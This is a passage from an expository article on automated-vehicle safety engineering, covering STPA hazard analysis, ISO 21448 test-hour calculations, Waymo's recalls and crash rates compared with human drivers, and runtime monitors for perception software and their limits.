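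Conrad and Schildbach could go into this much detail because they analysed only one component, but they had to make strong assumptions about the rest of the car. They assumed that the planner receives fully accurate maps and reliable predictions of other vehicles' movements, with known margins of error. Several remedies also place requirements on other software. For example, another program has to recognise that drivers are forming an ambulance corridor and switch the planner to the right mode. If that program recognises the corridor too late, the hazard returns, even though the planner meets its new specification. The planner may also wait for ever where two lanes merge and nobody clearly has priority, a problem that Conrad and Schildbach left to future research.

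### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison to date, STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The results of published comparisons vary more.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train-door controller, an antilock braking system and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Each group used a different method on each system, so that each method was used once on each system. The table gives the average results.

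| Method | Share of all software safety requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA scored highest on both measures of what the students found, and the difference in the first column was statistically significant. But that column adds up to exactly 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice in the total. If so, the column measures how much the groups wrote down and doesn't show whether STPA found what the other methods found.

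The times contradict the claim of lower cost, at least for beginners. The STPA groups used nearly all of each two-hour session and might have found more with more time. Per hour, they still found slightly more than the FMEA groups, about 23% of the total against 21%. These results come from nine group reports by students with two hours of training in each method. Experienced engineers might do better with the methods they know.

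A second comparison may be more relevant to practitioners because it used a real type of car system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carried out an FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Their FMEA was broad enough to cover software as well as hardware, and its failure modes included false activation of the brakes, with possible causes such as software defects and errors at the interfaces between programs. That failure mode is almost the same as the unsafe control action "brakes when braking leads to a hazard".

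*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, another method engineers often recommend for software-heavy systems. Overall, the evidence suggests that STPA leads people to consider timing and interactions they might otherwise forget, though an FMEA team that analyses functions as well as parts can get much of the same benefit. None of these comparisons measured whether the extra findings would have prevented accidents.

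### Objections and replies

One objection is that the results depend on the analyst thinking of the relevant circumstances. Leveson and Thomas provide a good example, although they use it to show that systems can go wrong without a failure. A rental company in Washington State fitted cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, its movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. An STPA of the device would have found the problem only if someone had considered that a parked car might be on a ferry.

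*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives scenarios a formal structure to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make it easier to notice, for instance, that nobody has considered late feedback, but it cannot reveal a circumstance that is missing from the analysis altogether. Crash databases help with that, but they cover only past crashes and are incomplete. The American database did not identify reversible lanes, so Becker and colleagues had to judge without data how severe a crash in one would be.

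Another objection is that STPA provides no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that a failure has a meaningful probability only if it follows a statistical pattern, and that failures of software and people do not. They rank findings by the losses that could result. The figures in other methods are also less reliable than they appear. Sulaman and colleagues, for example, used their judgement to rate the probability of each failure from 1 to 5.

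The reply is only partly convincing. Ranking by loss barely separates the scenarios for a lane change, because almost all of them can end in death or injury. And although the early gap check has no failure rate, engineers can count how often cars approach at 180 km/h, the condition that makes the check dangerous. They can use an STPA scenario to decide what to measure, even if the method itself produces no number.

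No one can prove that an STPA is complete. The 150 judgements in the American study cover every combination of the chosen commands, situations and guidewords, but the analysts may have left some out. FMEA and fault trees have the same weakness, so there is reason to distrust any claim that an analysis has found all the hazards.

Language models might reduce the work of STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that uses them for several STPA tasks, and reports high accuracy on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. That is promising for routine work such as keeping the links between entries correct. But agreement with existing analyses would not show that a language model can find hazards that the analysts missed.

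### Searching for scenarios by computer

A program can try far more situations than a group of analysts can discuss. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on methods for finding critical scenarios, meaning those with a risk of harm that engineers need to consider explicitly.

In a typical search, engineers describe a kind of scenario and give a range for each quantity in it. For the lane change, the quantities might be the approaching car's speed and its distance at the moment of the check. The program chooses a value for each, simulates the encounter and calculates a score for how dangerous it was, such as the shortest time to collision. It then uses the scores to choose the next values, concentrating on the combinations that look most dangerous.

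In the invented car with the early check, only a small range of speeds and distances is dangerous. If the approaching car is 72 km/h faster, its driver has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared only if it was between 100 and 147 metres behind at the moment of the check. The radar would have detected a closer car, and one further back would have had enough room. If the speed difference is below about 55 km/h, no distance is dangerous. A search over a wide range of speeds would probably find the dangerous cases quickly. But if the engineers assumed that nobody drives faster than 130 km/h, the difference could never exceed 22 km/h, and even a billion simulations would not find them.

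The search can also miss hazards when the simulation is too simple. If the simulated radar always reports correct distances, the search will not find hazards caused by a film of water on the real one. Searching only for perception errors has the opposite problem, as Zhang and colleagues note, because the tracker would stop many of those errors from affecting the car's driving. Simulating the complete system avoids both problems in principle, but each run takes longer, so the program can try fewer scenarios.

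Hazards that arise only from combinations of conditions are also difficult to find. Conrad and Schildbach planned simulations with extreme values of wind, friction, vehicle mass and other quantities, but there were too many combinations to manage, so they limited the plan to two extreme values at a time. With 15 quantities, each at its minimum or maximum, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but only 420 pairs of extreme values. However, a car that becomes unstable only when a strong crosswind, a slippery road and a heavy load occur together would pass every test.

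Zhang and colleagues list coverage among the open problems and know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely. Without such a definition, engineers cannot say what share of the possible scenarios a search has covered. The specialists Becker and colleagues interviewed combine the methods. For example, when a test drive reveals a new kind of scenario, they simulate many variations of it. They agreed that they would probably never find every unknown hazardous scenario, and those they miss become part of the residual risk.

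## Measuring the risk that remains

Before a manufacturer sells an automated car, it has to show that the residual risk, which remains after safety measures, is acceptably low. ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer do this by qualitative argument alone, but an annex explains how to turn a limit on harm into a number of test hours. Once the cars are on the road, recalls and crash rates provide further evidence.

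### From a limit on harm to test hours

The calculation starts from an acceptance criterion, here the highest rate of harm that the manufacturer will tolerate. ISO suggests several ways to justify such a limit, for instance by requiring the car to be at least as safe as human drivers. Severe accidents are so rare that testing for them directly would take far too long, so engineers count the hazardous behaviour that precedes them. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Putze and colleagues examine is

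*A* = *R* × *e* × *c* × *s*.

*A* is the tolerable rate of harm and *R* is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The other three factors are probabilities: *e* that the behaviour happens in a scenario where it can lead to harm, *c* that nobody then brings the situation under control, and *s* that the uncontrolled situation leads to severe harm.

Suppose a manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from cars that brake for road signs. Another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 10% of the collisions cause a severe injury. The tolerable rate of needless braking is then

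*R* = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once in 100,000 hours.

The engineers also need to know how long the test cars must drive without a single case. ISO's example assumes a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing no event in *t* hours is then e^(−*Rt*). For a confidence level α, this probability may be at most 1 − α, which gives a test time of

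*t* = −ln(1 − α) / *R*.

ISO calls this amount of testing a validation target. For 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the cars must drive about 300,000 hours without braking needlessly. A hundred cars driving day and night would finish in about four months. If the engineers counted injuries instead, the tolerable rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour and the test would take 300 million hours of driving, or about 340 years with the same hundred cars.

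95% confidence means that a car exactly at the limit would pass such a test 5% of the time. Even a car that brakes needlessly a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300,000 hours and failing the test. If the manufacturer plans in advance to allow one event, the test has to last about 474,000 hours to give the same confidence.

### Problems with the formula

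Putze and colleagues found three faults in ISO's example. One is that each probability depends only on the step just before it. The chance of a severe injury, for example, depends on the loss of control but not on what the car did to cause it. Suppose 10% of all collisions cause severe injuries, but 50% of those that follow needless braking on a motorway do. An engineer who uses the general figure will tolerate five times as much needless braking as they should. With the right figure, the test takes 1.5 million hours instead of 300,000.

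The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm, as in the example of the ice on the truck. If ten behaviours can each cause the injury and the manufacturer allows each to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the total rate of harm may reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the limit. Dividing the limit equally among the ten lowers the allowed rate for each to 10⁻⁶ per hour and raises the test time to 3 million hours, though the same hours can count for all ten.

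Finally, ISO's example treats *e*, *c* and *s* as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the automated car itself. A car that prefers motorways, for instance, will spend more time behind trucks than one that avoids them. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence for each probability, or at least a reason why data from other cars will do. Small errors matter because they multiply. The formula cuts the required driving by a factor of a thousand when all three probabilities are 0.1, but if they are 0.2 instead, the required test time rises eightfold, to 2.4 million hours.

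Putze and colleagues propose a sum instead:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* | *T*) × P(*E* | *B*, *T*) × P(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*).

The sum runs over every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*. Each probability is now conditional on everything earlier in the chain. If the two routes by which ice can injure someone contribute 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, each is below a limit of 10⁻⁸, but together they may exceed it. The sum is an upper bound because it counts an accident twice if both routes contribute to it.

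The bound holds only if every injury comes from a combination the engineers have identified, which is a large assumption for a car on public roads.

### What ten million kilometres can miss

The sum leaves out any triggering condition that nobody has thought of. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance of relevant aspects of the system being modelled. It differs from statistical uncertainty, which engineers can express as a probability, such as the 5% chance that a car at the limit passes the test. ISO 21448 has no guidance on how many unknown triggering conditions are acceptable, and Burton and McDermid think some will inevitably remain in systems this complex.

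How much testing helps depends on how many kinds of triggering condition there are. In a hypothetical example, two cars each meet a dangerous condition once per 10,000 km on average. The first car's conditions are of 10,000 rare kinds, while the second's are of only 100 kinds, each a hundred times more common. Engineers test both cars for 10 million km, then fix every problem they have seen.

| | 10,000 kinds | 100 kinds |
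|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million km | 1 million km |
| Expected encounters during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of missing a given kind | e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% | e^(−10) ≈ 0.005% |
| Fall in the total rate after the fixes | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

After about 950 separate problems have been fixed, the first car will still meet a dangerous condition about once per 11,000 km, while the second car will meet almost none after only 100 fixes. Judged by the number of problems fixed, the first car's test programme would look very successful.

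The number of encounters is the same for both cars, so it cannot tell the engineers which situation they are in. Repeats can. In the test of the first car, about 905 kinds turn up exactly once, while in the test of the second, nearly every kind turns up several times. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of encounters and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

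share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

For the first car this gives 905/1,000, or about 90%, which matches the table. For the second it gives practically zero. Engineers can therefore use the Good-Turing method to estimate part of what they don't know without identifying what they have missed.

The estimate has practical limits. Someone has to decide which encounters are of the same kind, and an engineer who files every flood, puddle and burst water main under "water" will see more repeats and get a lower estimate. The test driving has to resemble later use, since a test in Arizona provides little information about driving in snow. The engineers also have to notice each encounter, including those in which the car behaved dangerously but nobody was nearby. Finally, the estimate covers only how often unseen conditions will occur, and a manufacturer also needs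 to know how much harm they will do.

### New software and old evidence

Test hours are evidence about the software version in use at the time. When a manufacturer releases a new version, it has to argue that the earlier hours still apply. The interaction that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses first appeared with the August 2025 release, so no amount of earlier safe driving around buses could have ruled it out.

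A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would collect 300,000 hours in ten days, so the manufacturer could repeat the test for needless braking after every release. Testing directly for injuries would take the same fleet 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the manufacturer would replace the software many times before the test ended.

Old evidence keeps some of its value. If a release changes only the handling of parking spaces, the record on motorways probably still applies, and if a release fixes known problems, the old record may understate the new version's safety. But the school-bus case arose from a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and many other functions could depend on those predictions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that a defective update could cause a cluster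 of severe crashes before the manufacturer could withdraw it. A forecast that treats crashes as random and independent would not predict such a cluster.

### Waymo's recalls since 2024

Waymo has filed at least eight recalls with NHTSA since the start of 2024. In the six reports it filed up to the summer of 2026, it left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported", so the causes below come from its defect descriptions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the two latest recalls.

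| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Cause, as Waymo described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Wrong prediction of the towed truck's motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole and no hard road edge on the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | The way the software detected them or responded to them |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Priority for getting out of other vehicles' way |
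| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded road | Slowing but not stopping for water |
| June 2026, amended July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances", not further explained |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Something temporarily hid the officer |

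None of these descriptions mentions a broken part. The school buses and the flood look mainly like gaps in the specification, and the towed truck looks mainly like a limit of the prediction software. For the chains and gates, Waymo's wording fits either explanation. The hidden officer may involve both, because the sensors could not detect the officer and the software evidently had no adequate rule for remembering the signal.

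The utility pole comes closest to a malfunction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four things had to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge in front of it.
- The perception software gave it a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

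Waymo said it would update the map so that it "meets Waymo specifications" near such poles, which implies that the map had not met them before. A map that departs from its specification is arguably a systematic fault. In *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, in which case ordinary test drives would not have revealed the problem. He also asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have gone unnoticed through reviews, simulation and road testing. The score was low whatever the driving conditions, so a check of the scores alone might have found the problem.

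The table lists recalls, which manufacturers file for defects that many cars share. If one car's lidar burns out, a mechanic replaces it without a recall, so the table cannot show how often malfunctions endanger people. Waymo's descriptions also do not rule out coding mistakes, since a programming error could have produced the low damage score or the wrong prediction.

Crash statistics do not settle the question either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used companies' reports of crashes involving level 4 cars. It recorded details such as the type of crash and whether the automated car was the main contributor, but not whether anything had malfunctioned. Outsiders would struggle to add that distinction because it depends on whether the car followed its specification, which a short crash report does not include.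 Investigators can work it out for a single accident when they have the car's records, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash, but one investigation does not show what share of a fleet's crashes happened without a malfunction.

The recalls also cast doubt on the assumption that hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle through Phoenix. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. This configuration was probably "exceptionally rare", as Waymo said, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same object. The construction-zone events in Phoenix and the San Francisco area also came in groups.

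Such clusters make a test without incidents less convincing. If needless braking events came in groups of five, a rate of one event in 100,000 hours would mean one group in 500,000 hours. The test cars would need to drive about 1.5 million hours, five times the original target, to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one group.

Some problems were much more frequent than others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo had identified these collisions as something to improve before NHTSA asked about them. The flood, by contrast, came after Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. New kinds of problem were still appearing at that stage, partly because Waymo kept expanding to cities and roads with new conditions.

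### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo, which publishes its own comparison with human drivers, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
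| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and the human crashes from police records. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, it also raises the human rate for reported injuries. The result does not depend heavily on this last correction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

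The figure for serious injuries is less certain than its size suggests. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more serious-injury crashes over the same distance, which implies about 58 for them and 3 for Waymo. With so few Waymo crashes, the estimate is sensitive to chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

Deaths are harder to judge, and Waymo groups them with serious injuries. Koopman and Widen give an American rate of about one death per 74 million miles. By the formula for test time, a fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is below that rate, or about 350 million miles if the test allowed one death. Waymo's total mileage lies between these two distances, and many versions of its software drove those miles.

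Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, although they also had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Companies must report even trivial contacts by automated cars, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and cases such as crashes on private property. They accepted an answer when two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the other cases by discussion. They judged only 22% of the crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police.

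Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive, a reduction of 68%. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the rate is based on 64 crashes, which implies about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was too small to mean much. In Waymo's newer data, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, the rate of injury crashes is 84% below the human benchmark.

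The two comparisons use different kinds of crash and different periods, and both favour Waymo by a wide margin. Differences in reporting alone seem unlikely to explain that. But IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer "on a limited scale". The study ended in 2024, so it does not cover the software behind the later recalls. Neither human benchmark includes freeways, so the figures do not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the roads where the cars entered closed lanes.

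The human benchmark also includes many old cars. Koopman and Widen warn that a new automated car may owe part of its safety advantage to equipment that human-driven cars can also have, such as automatic emergency braking. They call this a risk subsidy. In their hypothetical example, emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement, and switching on the automation makes the car less safe. Nobody has shown that this applies to Waymo, but comparing it with human drivers in new, well-equipped cars would be a stricter test.

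Crash rates are also a weak measure of the hazards in these recalls because they leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus adds nothing to the crash rate unless it hits something. Waymo counts only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object touches its car, in line with police records. If a Waymo car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo does not count the crash.

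Even when the car behind hits the Waymo, we can't tell from the statistics whether the Waymo needed to brake. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. Inattentive drivers in the cars behind would explain most of this difference, since an automated car has little control over them, but needless braking would have the same effect on the figures.

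### Can a good average excuse a known hazard?

In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed licensing automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The German car industry calls this a positive risk balance. By the crash rates above, Waymo's cars meet that condition on city streets, at least for injuries. It is harder to say whether a positive risk balance excuses a specific danger that the company knows about.

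Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. In their extreme example, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept this. One objection is that the cars have shifted risk onto a vulnerable group. Another is that the deaths follow a pattern, which suggests that engineers could prevent them at reasonable cost.

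Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, takes the other side. After the IIHS study, he said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He added in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. His warning is fair because a dramatic failure attracts more attention than hundreds of avoided crashes, and a regulator who reacts only to failures could end up with more injuries.

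Much of the disagreement disappears if a company or regulator decides separately whether the fleet should keep driving and whether engineers must fix the known problem. The average matters a great deal for the first decision. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it was covering roughly 17 million miles a month by the summer. By its own figures, it has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove all those miles instead, there would be about 50 more injury crashes a month. The real number would be lower because some of the miles are driven without passengers, and nobody would need to replace those trips.

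The average matters little in deciding whether to fix the problem, because the company can usually remove the danger and keep the benefit. It may not have to stop the whole fleet while it makes the fix. The Austin school district asked for the cars to be kept off the roads while school buses were running, which would have reduced service far less than a full stop.

ISO 21448 supports Koopman and Widen's position. Putze and colleagues report that the standard calls for engineers to show both that the residual risk is below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario could create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. American recall practice also supports the position. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the company's cars over the school bus problem. Waymo also recalled its software over the collision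 with the towed truck, although it judged both the severity and the likelihood to be low.

The rule that no group may be worse off becomes unreliable when people divide road users into too many groups, because at least one group will have done worse, if only by chance. In the IIHS study, automated cars in Austin had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but the sample was too small to conclude that risk had been transferred to the city's residents. A known mechanism is better evidence than a bad result for a small group. Waymo's engineers could explain why their cars drove past school buses, so they did not need to wait for a statistically significant difference in injuries to children.

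## Design measures and operating limits

ISO 21448 sets out four groups of design measures for hazards that a car can cause without malfunctioning: changing the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing misuse. A separate clause covers the operation phase, when the manufacturer monitors cars on the road.

### Five families of measures

| Measure | Example | What it acts on | Help against conditions nobody foresaw |
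|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system | A longer-range sensor, a corrected rule | The functional insufficiency | Little, unless the change is a general one, such as adding another kind of sensor |
| Restricting the function | No driving in fog, a lower top speed | Exposure to triggering conditions, severity of harm | Some, because a slower car has more time to deal with any surprise |
| Handing over authority | A takeover request, a stop at the roadside | Control of the car once the software reaches a limit | Only if the software or a person notices the limit in time |
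| Countering misuse | A camera that watches the driver | Direct and indirect misuse | A good deal at level 2, if it keeps the driver watching the road |
| Monitoring in use | A record of every needless hard stop | Insufficiencies that earlier work missed | Yes, but only after the first encounters |

The makers of the car that brakes for road signs could use most of these measures. They could train the classifier on more signs, limit how hard the car may brake at motorway speeds, or let the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. Once the cars are on the road, they could look for places where many of them brake with no obstacle ahead. Each measure has a drawback. A limit on braking, for instance, also weakens the car's response to a real obstacle.

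Restrictions work even before anyone has found the cause of a hazard. A manufacturer that doesn't know why its software misreads signs at dusk can still keep its cars off the road at dusk. Lowering speed is the most general restriction, because it shortens the stopping distance whatever the obstacle is. The car with the short-range sensor, which needed 90 metres to stop from 108 km/h, would need only 26 metres at half that speed. However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that something also has to keep the car from operating outside its ODD, and by default that is the automated system itself.

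If a car cannot finish a trip, it should reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk. ISO compares this condition to the safe state in functional safety, but the minimal risk condition is often harder to reach. An airbag controller that detects a fault can switch itself off and light a warning lamp, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

Clearer displays are one measure against misuse. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) used a driving simulator to test an interface that clearly shows drivers the system's functions and state. This should reduce mode confusion, but a display can only show limits that the software has recognised. At level 2, the driver must still watch the road and can respond to conditions the software misses, so a good driver-monitoring camera may protect people from more unforeseen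 conditions than a better obstacle detector would.

### Where driving software goes wrong

To choose among these measures, engineers need to know which parts of a driving system give wrong results. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. In a disengagement, automated driving ends and the test driver takes over. Functional insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did.

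That is one of the few figures that separate the two causes, but it is rough. Many reports were vague, and the researchers counted a fault only where a report clearly described one. A disengagement is also not an injury, and test drivers often take over as a precaution.

Fu and colleagues also watched ten hours of public videos of automated cars and compared the street with how each car's display showed it. They found 71 scenarios in which the software was wrong. In 62 of them, the error could have led to a collision or another dangerous situation if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. They sorted the errors into 16 types in four groups. The table adds measures from their review of earlier work.

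| Group | Kinds of error | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | A missed object, or one that does not exist | Better sensors, sensor fusion, detailed maps |
| Traffic rules | 2 | A misread traffic light | A check of the planned path against traffic rules |
| Motion plan | 3 | An unsafe path | A check of the planned path against safety limits |
| ODD | 3 | Heavy rain classified as light | Handover to the driver, if there is time |

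Researchers have proposed putting several different driving systems in one car. They ran three, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through identical traffic in a simulator and counted 42 errors. Apollo was the most capable, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, in a version meant for parking, detected the cyclist earlier.

A simple majority vote would make poor use of such differences, because it would choose to drive on even if one of three systems planned to stop for a child. Fu and colleagues therefore propose checking each system's plan against every system's picture of the road, which gives nine combinations for three systems. The plan to drive on then looks dangerous in any picture that includes the child. Their design, Daruma, would give control to the system that scores best. They have not shown that it works on the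 road, since a script drove the simulated car while the three systems only observed.

Fu and colleagues accept that some conditions will defeat all the systems at once. They picture these conditions as a hole through every layer, and they see the designer's task as making that hole small.

### How often different sensors miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same public driving data and recorded which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 objects. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

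| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The two detectors missed the same objects about one and a half times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are hard for both, but the excess remains within every distance band. Small or partly hidden objects are probably also hard for both. Many of the missed objects would not have affected the car's driving, so the miss rates are not rates of dangerous errors.

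Adding the camera still reduced the share of objects that the car would miss from 39.8% to 31.2%. Detection improved most for cones, bicycles and pedestrians. It would be a mistake to multiply the two sensors' miss rates and report the result as the risk.

Using different kinds of sensors does not protect against problems in how their data fit together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of bad calibration, which shifts the reported positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

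### Monitors and their blind spots

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the driving software while the car is moving and can trigger a safer response, such as slowing down. It can only detect departures from the definition of normal or safe behavior built into it. For example, a monitor might use the driving software's predictions to check that the car's planned path stays clear of every pedestrian's predicted path. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, the monitor will approve a path that hits them. Giving the monitor a separate prediction program does not help if both programs are based on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks.

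The same difficulty appears in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of a monitored car in a car park. One monitor compared the camera's results with the lidar's. When the researchers put a poster of a car on a box in the road, the camera software classified it as a truck and the lidar software did not, so the monitor stopped the car. Another monitor checked for camera images unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from those data.

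For unfamiliar scenes, the design by Aslam and colleagues also includes a backup that groups lidar points by written rules and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If the cylinders are upright, they will not fit a person lying down. The people who wrote the rules would then have made the same assumption as those who collected the training images, that pedestrians stand. The backup might still detect something in the road, but the researchers have not yet tested the switch to it.

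Measured results for monitors are modest so far. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor trained to use activity inside a lidar detector to recognise when the detector had missed a road user ahead. About 15% of the test frames contained such a miss. The figures below apply the paper's best results to 1,000 frames.

| Share of bad frames the monitor must catch | Bad frames caught | False alarms |
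|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 |
| 95% | 145 | 643 |

A car that braked at every alarm in the stricter setting would make little progress. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism by itself. They also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning, and it did worse than chance. This is probably because busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector is sure about.

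Using knowledge from outside the detector can help more. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that compares a detector's internal activity with that of a general-purpose image model and rejects images where the two do not match. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In accepted images of rain, snow and fog, it found 71.4%. In accepted images of six unfamiliar kinds, including sketches and tattoos, it found an average of only 34.2%, so the monitor was accepting many images in which the detector missed most of the people.

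Detecting unfamiliar conditions also takes longer without advance information about them. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a method that detects when conditions have become unfamiliar to software that predicts other vehicles' paths. The method took 8.2 time steps to detect the change when given full information about how the data would change. Without that information, it took 12.4 steps, about 50% longer, but false alarms did not increase.

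### Knowing when the car has left its limits

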